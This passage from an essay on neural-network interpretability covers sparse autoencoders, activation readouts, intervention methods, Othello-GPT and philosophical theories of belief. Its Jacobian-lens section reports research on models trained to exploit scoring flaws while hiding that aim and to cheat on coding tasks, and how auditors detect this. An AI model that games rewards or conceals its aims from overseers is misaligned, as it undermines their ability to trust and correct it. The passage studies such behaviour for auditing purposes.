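They also prove that two runs must nearly agree if four conditions hold:

1. Both autoencoders rebuild almost every activation with a squared error of at most $\epsilon$.
2. The directions that are active together are close enough to right angles. More exactly, if we pool the latents active on any two inputs, then every list $z$ of strengths for them satisfies $(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$, where $D$ is the matrix of dictionary directions.
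3. The latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two of them always appear together.
4. Within each combination, the strengths vary over a range of values.

The second condition rules out the small dictionary, because the nonzero strengths $0.6$, $0.8$ and $-1$ produce a zero activation, $0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2 - d_3 = 0$. When all four conditions hold, the two runs have nearly the same dictionary and strengths, apart from the order of the latents and reversals of sign. The remaining difference goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does.

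Researchers would need a theorem of this kind before treating a network's latents as a well-defined set. But the theorem concerns agreement between runs, and it would still hold if both runs had a latent for "French city" when the network uses "French" and "city" separately. Nelson and colleagues do not claim to recover the true properties, and they describe identifiability as a "bare minimum". The first condition also covers almost every activation the network could produce, so researchers can only estimate from a sample whether it holds.

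Current autoencoders are some way from meeting the conditions. On artificial data without noise, Nelson and colleagues' best design had an error of 0.001, and the active latents overlapped by 99.7%. On Pythia, the same design had an error of 0.148, compared with 0.166 for the standard design, and its overlap of 37.5% was slightly worse than the standard design's. Allowing latents to have negative strengths, a simpler change, raised the overlap to 63% even though it slightly increased the error. The error would presumably have to fall much further before the theorem applied in practice.

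A researcher can train several autoencoders and keep only the latents that recur across them. This filters out latents that appear by chance in a single run, but not those that result from a bias shared by every run, such as a bias toward frequent combinations.

### Interpretable latents from random parts

Researchers often treat latents that make sense to people as a sign of success. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting latents scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained transformers. As with the sentiment probe on the random BERT, the latents could be picking up information that was already in the text.

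Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the trained network, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and randomising parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions instead. In a third, they trained the dictionary directions but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

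The third version did nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90, and its latents had sensible descriptions such as "words expressing kindness". However, this version was only partly random. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with a random direction and still have one of 0.6 with a meaningful direction, which is a strong resemblance in a space of 2,304 dimensions. There was also no restriction on what the encoder could learn.

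The fully fixed versions are a better test, and on some measures they did much worse than the ordinary autoencoder. In one design, they accounted for 58% and 60% of the variation in the activations, against 85% for the ordinary one. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the latents had labels that scored above 0.7. But they did almost as well on another common measure, in which researchers find the single latent that best predicts a property, such as the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story, and take high accuracy as evidence that the autoencoder has isolated that property. At one setting, an autoencoder with a random dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as the ordinary one. When a dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, some of them will match almost any property by chance.

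Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders. That seems right, since the ordinary autoencoder may have found real structure that these tests are not sensitive enough to detect. But anyone who reports a high interpretability score as evidence should also report the score of a partly random autoencoder.

Another test is whether latents are useful. If they correspond to the units that a network uses, a classifier built from a few of them should be more accurate when data is poor than a probe whose direction must be learned from that data. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 with scarce examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. So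 if a researcher already knows which property she is looking for, an ordinary probe is usually at least as good. Sparse autoencoders remain more useful for suggesting properties she hadn't thought of.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the early enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders came from the hope that a large enough dictionary would describe a network completely. This would require the network to represent everything it computes with as directions, each standing for one property that people can understand. Some researchers call this the strong feature hypothesis. If it were true, a safety researcher could search the dictionary for dangerous entries. A weaker hypothesis, that networks represent many properties as directions, has much better support.

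One objection is that properties have no natural size. "Dog" might be one property or a few hundred, one for each breed, and an autoencoder with a separate latent for each training activation would reconstruct every activation perfectly but explain nothing. Peng and colleagues provide a partial answer. Their largest dictionaries still contained broad latents alongside the narrow ones, in chains such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns / rosti".

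Some properties also do not seem to fit on a single direction. In 2024, Josh Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday. The circle could be a pattern formed by several directions that are active in varying proportions, and Peng and colleagues show that small sets of latents do reproduce such patterns for dates and colours. But a person who reads the latents one by one would still miss the circle, which the network may be using.

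Other directions might matter to the computation without representing anything in the text. For example, a program that sorts a list has to track how far it has got. If a network had a direction for something similar, the passages that activate it most strongly might have nothing obvious in common, and a researcher would probably discard it as uninterpretable. She would have to study the computation before she could understand the direction.

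The most serious objection is that a system can behave according to a rule that no part of it represents. An adding machine gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 because of how all its parts work together, and no single part represents the principle that order makes no difference. Defenders can reply that the hypothesis only covers variables that the network computes with, and that this principle isn't one. That reply saves the hypothesis but makes it less useful to safety researchers. If a network's tendency to mislead users arises in the same way, even a complete and correctly labelled dictionary of features will have no entry for it.

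### Descriptions in ordinary language

Other methods skip the dictionary and produce words directly from an activation. In LatentQA (2024) and its successors, activation oracles, researchers train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what role that model is playing. This is much more flexible than a fixed list of latents because the answer can be a full sentence about anything. But the training requires activations for which researchers already know the right answers, so it reintroduces labels and the danger of aliasing.

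It is also hard to tell whether an answer comes from the activation or from the answering model's general knowledge. If the activation reveals that the text is about a used-car dealer, the answering model may guess from that alone that somebody is lying. A researcher could check this by giving another model the text without the activation and comparing the answers. She can also test the method on a model in which she has planted a secret, but she has no answer to check against when she asks about a model whose secrets she doesn't know.

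Natural-language autoencoders don't need labels. One network writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers can test the description on any input, including new ones, by measuring the error in the rebuilt activation. However, this tests the description as a whole, so the second network may rebuild the activation well from nine accurate sentences and one invented one. The two networks might also come to use a phrase in an unusual sense, since training rewards them for accurate rebuilding and not for plain English.

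#### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a simpler method with less room for invention. They call it the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ would change the final layer's activations at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

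$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the activation's position and $t'$ is that position or any later one. To read an activation, the method multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's last step, which turns a final activation into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such an activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later, across many contexts.

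In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Midway through the sentence, the top tokens included "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, although the model wrote neither. Target words like these almost never appeared among the top tokens when the researchers asked the model only to copy.

In one test of the method, the researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped the directions for two items before it answered. The new item usually rose to the top of the model's possible answers. They also tried the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its training's scoring system and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparison model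 without the hidden aim.

This last result is impressive, but the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who did not know the secret would have to pick them out from hundreds of other tokens at different layers and positions. At some positions the top tokens make no sense, and in roughly the first third of the layers they are mostly noise.

The absence of a word is even harder to interpret. In one test, the model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked it to name the part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the readout while the model was reading. When they asked only for the next word, "adjective" did not appear, though the model still used the property and produced an adjective. More generally, the part of an activation that the lens can put into words accounted for at most 10% of the variation at any layer.

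The lens also gives a list of single tokens without showing how they fit together. "Paris", "France", "Peru" and "false" could all appear whether the model represented "Paris is in France" as false or "Paris is in Peru" as false. The list can suggest what a state is about, but it does not identify a claim that could be true or false.

Aliasing can also affect the words. When the researchers told the model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence, "bridge" appeared anyway, along with "damn". Across 40 such concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, but never when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure to suppress the thought. But it failed in nearly every trial, so the failure and the instruction almost always occurred together, and the researchers acknowledge that the instruction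 alone might have produced the word.

A similar ambiguity affects the result that matters most for detecting deception. The researchers examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary requests, such as one for a program to check credit card numbers, the top tokens at the start of its reply included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". They describe this as a representation of deceptive intent. But many of the same words already appeared in an earlier version of the model, which had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. That version may already have been disposed to deceive, or the documents may only have made it more likely to associate coding with fraud.

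## Does changing a state reveal what it represents?

A direction such as $\theta$ could reliably indicate truth to a researcher without anything else in the network depending on it. It would then be like the needle of a fuel gauge, which shows whether a car is about to stop but has no effect on the engine when turned by hand. A probe in Jayabahu's game may be an example, since it recovered the secret bit, but pushing activations along its direction made hardly any false answers truthful.

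Researchers can test whether a network depends on a state by changing that state during a run. If the output changes, the state affects it, which a correlation alone could not show. Interventions give much weaker evidence about which property the state represents.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose the model reads "The city of Paris is in France. This statement is" and continues with "TRUE". The researcher can change the activation $h$ at the full stop in three ways.

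Ablation removes information. She can erase the truth score by setting it to a neutral value $m$, halfway between the average scores of true and false sentences:

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot\theta - m}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

The intervention moves the activation along $\theta$ until its score is $m$, leaving its components orthogonal to $\theta$ unchanged. If later layers depend on the score, the model should then assign similar probabilities to "TRUE" and "FALSE".

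Patching replaces an activation with one from another run, as Marks and Tegmark did when they swapped activations between statements about Toronto and Chicago. If the researcher patches in the activation from "The city of Paris is in Peru" and the model's answer changes to "FALSE", something in that activation affects the answer. She can narrow this down with subspace patching, which copies only the score along $\theta$ and keeps the rest of the original activation.

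Steering adds a multiple of a direction $\theta$ to a state $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha\theta$, and does not need a second input sentence. The number $\alpha$ sets how far the state moves and whether it moves along $\theta$ or opposite to it.

These methods go beyond correlation because they change the state without changing its usual causes. True sentences have high scores along $\theta$, but they also differ from false ones in other ways, any of which might produce the model's answer. When the researcher changes only the score, the sentence and the rest of the activation stay the same, so a different answer must be due to the change in score.

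### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned three conditions that many philosophers place on representation into tests for neural networks. For a layer's activations to represent a property, they should carry information about it, the network should use that information to perform its task, and it should be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition.

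In the formal version, $h(s)$ is the activation for input $s$, $Z$ is the property, $p_Z(s)$ gives the correct labels as probabilities, and $g_Z$ is a probe for $Z$. The activations carry information about $Z$ if a researcher can find a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on a set $T$ of held-out inputs is below a chosen threshold:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s\in T}\ell\big(p_Z(s),\, g_Z(h(s))\big) < \text{threshold}$$

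A probe's expected loss sets a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the label. The truth of a city sentence has an entropy of one bit, so if the probe's expected loss is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about whether the sentence is true.

#### Testing for use

To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to remove it from the point of view of the later layers, and nobody knows exactly how those layers read it. Harding's solution is to consider every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for them, for example every accurate linear probe. An intervention $a$ counts as an ablation only if it makes all of these probes less certain:

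$$H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

It must also leave the predictions of probes for every other property $Y$ almost unchanged:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\Vert\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. Harding calls this second requirement the control condition.

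If an ablation makes the output worse in a way that fits the property, the network uses that information on the given input. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating grammatical number moves both probabilities to 50%, the result fits. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the ablation has disturbed tense rather than number.

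Real experiments only approximate this. In one common method, researchers repeatedly train a linear probe and remove the direction it uses, until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that a non-linear probe may still succeed, and that the removed directions may also carry information about other properties.

#### Testing for misrepresentation

To test whether an activation misrepresents a property, the researcher moves the probes' predictions closer to the correct labels, again leaving other properties alone:

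$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_Z(s) \,\Vert\, g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_Z(s) \,\Vert\, g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

If changing an activation to represent a property correctly improves the output in the expected way, the original activation misrepresented that property. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, changing the activation to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

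#### Applying the criteria to $\theta$

The direction $\theta$ meets the information criterion if it separates true from false sentences about new cities. To test the criterion for use, the researcher could ablate the score and check whether the model's answers move towards an even split between "TRUE" and "FALSE" while probes for the city and the country give the same predictions as before. Marks and Tegmark changed the model's answers with their pushes, which suggests that $\theta$ would meet this criterion too, at least for labelling statements.

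But she can't satisfy the control condition for common belief, because truth and common belief coincide throughout her sample. An ablation that makes $\theta$ less certain about one also makes it less certain about the other. Harding suggests running such experiments on inputs that have one property but not the other. If researchers cannot change one without the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

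"Sydney is the capital of Australia" does separate truth from common belief, because it is false but many people believe it. Suppose it has a high score and the model labels it "TRUE". The researcher lowers the score to that of a typical false sentence, and the model now writes "FALSE". The output has improved, so by Harding's criterion the activation misrepresented truth. But the answer would have changed the same way if $\theta$ represented common belief and the model based its answers on what people believe. The experiment shows that the high score caused the wrong answer. It reveals a misrepresentation only because the researcher has already chosen truth as the property and true answers as the task. Harding accepts that the criteria are relative to a chosen task and do little to decide between rival contents.

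### Othello-GPT

The best-known interventions of this kind involve the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the colour of a square depends on later moves as well as on who first played there.

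In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, with one token for each of the 60 squares on which a player can move. It had no information about the board, the colours or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a network trained without the quarter of possible games that open with C5 still had an error rate of 0.02%.

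Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% they misclassified on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%, compared with roughly 25% on the random network.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why even these accurate probes don't prove that the network represents the board. The activations might contain only the list of moves, in which case the probe could have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from the moves. Or the activations might contain the board in a form that the network never uses.

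To find out, Li and colleagues changed the board inside the network. They picked one square, for example a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activation $x$ in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss when the edited board counts as correct, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit at every later layer because those layers could otherwise recover the original board from earlier positions. If the network uses the board, it should predict moves that are legal on the edited board.

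Editing the activations that represent an Othello board usually changed a network's predicted moves to match the edited board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives results for 1,000 test cases. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors when the activations were left alone and 0.12 after the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which would be surprising if the network relied on stored sequences of moves.

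#### Black or white, mine or yours

Nanda and colleagues found that the network represented the board in a simple linear form, although the poor results from linear probes had suggested otherwise to Li and colleagues. Nanda's team trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of predicting its colour. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75.0%.

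A little algebra explains the gap. For an occupied square, let $c$ be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then

$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can read $m$ along one direction, but it cannot multiply $m$ by $t$, for the same reason that a straight line cannot separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply them, so it recovered the colours.

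Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, attributes the finding to the network playing both sides. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, so "mine" and "yours" are more natural properties for such a network. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, that attended only to one player's earlier moves and switched players every turn.

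With a linear probe, the intervention becomes a single addition at each layer. For example, adding the "mine" direction for E6 marks that square as belonging to the player about to move. Such interventions averaged 0.10 errors, about the same as Li and colleagues' more complicated method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average number of errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

The linear probes for black and white therefore failed partly because of the property the researchers chose. The same could happen with truth. Suppose an honest speaker and a liar take turns in a conversation, and a model tracks whether the current speaker asserts or denies each claim. Truth would then depend on the product of assertion and honesty, so a linear probe for truth could fail even though the model had enough information to work out which claims were true.

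A successful probe and intervention can also mislead, because intervening on a state cannot distinguish two properties that coincide on every input used. On black's turns in Othello, for example, "black" and "mine" (belonging to the player to move) label the same discs. A researcher who used only those turns would get an excellent linear probe for black discs. Adding the probe's direction to the state would turn discs black, which would seem to confirm her interpretation. On white's turns, however, the probe would get the colours the wrong way round, and adding the same direction would turn discs white.

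Even with both players' turns, the results do not show that the network represents discs on a board. Its predictions would be just as good if the 60 tokens stood for houses scattered around a town, as long as the same lines connected them. Whether its states are about a board or only about which moves can follow which depends on what gives a state its content.

#### Moves before the board

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, Othello-GPT often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it had all 64 squares right. This became increasingly common from about the thirtieth move. If the network always worked out the board and then chose a move, the correct board should be readable at the earlier layer. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut.

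Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in 1,000 endgame positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular computation) for choosing moves. An intervention can therefore show that a representation of the board affects the moves, but not that the network relies on it alone.

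### An effect through an unused pathway

Subspace patching can also produce exactly the expected effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2023. To see how it works, consider a very small network with three internal numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Let $x$ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and suppose that

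$$a = x, \qquad b = 0, \qquad c = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2b + c$$

The network's answer comes entirely from $c$. The number $a$ tracks truth but has no effect on the output, and $b$ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the researcher suspects that the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves out $c$, represents truth. She runs the network on a false sentence, which gives (−1, 0, −1) and an output of −1. A true sentence gives (1, 0, 1). The difference between them is (2, 0, 2), and the part of this difference along her direction is (1, 1, 0). Patching adds that part to the false sentence's activation:

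$$(-1, 0, -1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, -1)$$

The output is now 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same as for a true sentence. The direction combines a number that the network ignores with one that never normally changes, so this result wrongly suggests that she has found the network's representation of truth. If she removes $a$ from the direction, leaving (0, 1, 0), true and false sentences no longer differ along it, so patching does nothing. Researchers can make this check when they know which parts of an activation the later layers ignore.

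Makelov and colleagues also found directions of this kind in real language models. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, whose method searches for such directions, replied in 2024. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports one of their arguments, that the resulting explanations still help researchers predict and manipulate a model. This is a good defence if the aim is control, but it doesn't establish what the network represented before it was changed.

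### Backup pathways

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that a state has no role because removing it changes nothing. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified attention heads that copied the right name to the output. When they removed those heads, other heads did much of the copying instead.

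If a network keeps two copies of some information and can work with either, removing one copy at a time will make both seem unimportant. Harding recognises that such backups can hide the effect of an intervention in an early layer, and suggests looking at how the change affects the prediction readable from the next layer, before the rest of the network can compensate. Harding also warns that an intervention can push an activation far from its usual values. The output may then get worse simply because the later layers received input they don't normally process.

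### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A researcher can also test whether a network implements a whole algorithm, rather than testing one state at a time. She chooses which neurons correspond to each of the algorithm's internal variables, then runs the algorithm and the network on the same two inputs. She replaces a variable's value in one run of the algorithm with its value from the other run, does the same with the corresponding neurons in the network, and checks whether the two outputs still agree. This swap is called an interchange intervention. The alignment between the algorithm and the network is perfect if the outputs agree after every possible swap.

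In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues investigated how many rival explanations would pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only A is 1, check whether only B is 1, and output 1 if either is true. These algorithms have different internal variables, so they give different accounts of what the network represents.

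Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm. They also searched for circuits that computed XOR without the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits, each of which could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

Some of these explanations may differ only in trivial ways, but choosing the simplest still left more than one. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Training a network to compute more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number, so a large training task may rule out some alternatives. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge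 that language models might be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size would have to show why.

### Maps that can align anything

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved more generally in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can align almost any network with almost any algorithm if there is no limit on the maps between activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually assume that each variable corresponds to a few neurons or directions, but the general definition of an alignment also allows complicated non-linear maps. In one of the team's experiments, language models with random weights got a perfect alignment score on the task of completing sentences about people such as Mary and John, even though the models could not do the task at all.

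Different inputs generally produce different activations, even in a random network. A sufficiently powerful map can therefore identify the input from an activation, run the algorithm on that input, and output the value of any variable. After a swap, it can find an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

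#### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about physical systems in 1988. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, $s_1$ to $s_4$, over four seconds. If we define A as "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and B as "$s_2$ or $s_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. With other definitions, the rock could match any other automaton. Putnam concluded that because everything implements every automaton, having a mind must take more than implementing the right one.

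David Chalmers replied in 1996 that, besides passing through a matching series of states, a system must be one that would have made the right transitions if it had started in another state or received another input. He then found that a system with little more than a clock, a dial and a record of its inputs could meet this condition for simple automata. He therefore required automata whose states have several components, each matched to a separate part of the physical system, with the right causal connections between the parts.

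Interchange interventions already test what the network would do in other states, so Chalmers's first requirement does not exclude Sutter and colleagues' alignments. An activation that identifies its input plays much the same role as the record of inputs. Requiring separate parts for separate variables would exclude maps that mix all the neurons together, but it might also exclude the right answer, since networks may represent many properties with overlapping groups of neurons. It also would not guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues' XOR network had 159 alignments that used separate neurons for separate variables.

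The usual compromise is to allow only linear maps, which are too weak to run most algorithms by themselves. Researchers then need evidence that networks represent properties linearly. Othello-GPT provides some, since a fixed direction for "mine" predicted the board, and editing the network's state along that direction changed its moves as expected. This does not show that every network represents every property linearly.

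### Finding the same state twice

Even when researchers agree on what property a state represents, they may disagree about whether two experiments have found the same vehicle, meaning the pattern of activity that carries the content. Philosophers such as Egan hold that the content of a brain state depends partly on scientists' purposes, but treat its vehicle as real. One reason to think a vehicle is real is that scientists find it repeatedly, with different tools and in different brains. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, which is about neuroscience, Mace asks what makes two patterns the same. If a neuron responds to a picture, for example, the vehicle could be individual spikes, the timing of a series of spikes, or the average firing rate. No two brains are wired identically, so scientists also have to decide which similarities matter.

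Stimulating brain cells does not settle what their activity represents, because current tools change many things at once and it is unclear which change produced the effect. Neuroscientists ignore or average out details until patterns match across animals and experiments. Mace considers this good scientific practice but argues that it does not show that the brain itself uses the simplified pattern.

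Interpretability researchers can record every activation and change it exactly, so they don't have the same trouble with imprecise tools, but they still have to choose what counts as the same vehicle. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction at every layer of Othello-GPT, which could count as one vehicle or several. The choice also affects how researchers describe changes in a model. A researcher who identifies a truth representation by its direction may find that it stops tracking truth after further training. She could never find this if she identified it as whichever direction tracks truth, because a direction that stopped tracking truth would no longer count.

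Comparisons between models require a looser standard for calling two features the same, because models of different sizes have activation spaces of different dimensions. "The same feature" can only mean one with a similar role or a similar arrangement relative to other features. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and report that the models learned highly similar features for the board. This makes it unlikely that the original result was specific to one network.

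### Which claims does each kind of evidence support?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify interpretability claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It distinguishes associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about particular cases. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

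| Kind of evidence | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Researchers can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal or the model uses the information |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
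| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a particular change would have led it to refuse | The change would have prevented this answer | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Evidence for one claim in the table does not support the stronger claims below it. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish what is sufficient from what is necessary. If patching a set of neurons makes a model refuse, changing those neurons is enough to cause refusal, but the model may also be able to refuse without them. Similarly, researchers can use a steering direction to control a model, but the direction may combine several properties or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

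They think counterfactual claims largely cannot be verified without additional controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for single prompts, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what would have happened, whereas a doctor cannot go back and give the same patient a different treatment. It is much harder to verify that the researcher changed only the property she meant to change, which is the problem with Harding's control condition.

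Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure depends on the meaning given to verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use for any correlation and others for a causal role.

Interventions also cover only a finite set of inputs. The main Othello experiment used 1,000 test cases from a game with far too many positions to check, and the endgame results show that a network's methods can vary within a single game. Joshi and colleagues cite steering directions that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs and edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. The researcher could raise and lower the score along $\theta$ on every city sentence without learning whether the same change affects what the model writes on other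 subjects.

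## Can a belief or an intention be identified with an internal state?

Suppose the researcher's evidence shows that $\theta$ represents truth and that the network uses it in many kinds of task. If the score is high when the model reads "The city of Paris is in France", has she found the model's belief that Paris is in France?

Whether a belief can be identified with an internal state depends on what a belief is. If it is an inner state with the right content and effects, a researcher who identifies what an activation represents may have found at least part of a belief. If it is a pattern in what the model would say and do, no activation could be the belief itself, though an activation might still be a good sign of it.

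### Three views of belief

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that believing that Paris is in France means having an internal state with this content that plays the role of a belief. The state has to combine with other beliefs in reasoning and with desires in producing action. The role matters because a hope or a supposition can have the same content. Philosophers sometimes picture a mind as storing sentences in separate boxes, one for beliefs and one for desires, and using each sentence according to its box.

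On this view, a high score along $\theta$ would be only part of the belief about Paris, since "Lima is in Peru" also scores high. The rest of the activation would have to carry the content about Paris, and $\theta$ would mark that content as true. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that, to count as having beliefs, a model may need a mark of this kind and may have to use it when choosing what to write.

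Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a set of tendencies. Gilbert Ryle defended a version of this view in 1949, and Robert Stalnaker later defined belief and desire in terms of each other, in a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). On his definition, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Eric Schwitzgebel also includes tendencies to think and feel in certain ways, such as being surprised to learn that one was wrong. He regards a being with only some of these tendencies as a borderline believer, so a model that reasoned and acted as if Paris were in France but had no conscious experiences could be one.

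Interpretationists start by trying to make sense of a person as a whole. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts two versions of this approach from the 1970s. Donald Davidson's interpreter has only facts about behaviour, while David Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about a person and has to work out what that person believes, desires and means. Only Lewis's interpreter could therefore use an activation as evidence.

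In Daniel Dennett's version, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. Dennett still considered beliefs real, and in 1991 he compared them to patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. Small groups of squares called gliders return to the same shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The rules apply only to single squares, but someone who tracks gliders can predict much of what happens with far less effort. Dennett thought this was enough to make the pattern real.

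The three views often agree about particular cases. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated village, built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in 2023, in which a language model controls each character and a text file stores the character's memories and goals. One character's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. A representationalist can point to the sentence in the file that states the goal, a dispositionalist to the character's tendency to do whatever would help the party happen, and an interpretationist to the character's many conversations that would make little sense unless it had that goal.

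Here, however, the best candidate for the inner state is a line in a text file, not an activation. Someone who recorded the network's activations while the character chose its breakfast might find nothing about the party in them, because the software gave the network only the memories that seemed relevant.

### An open-ended pattern and its inner basis

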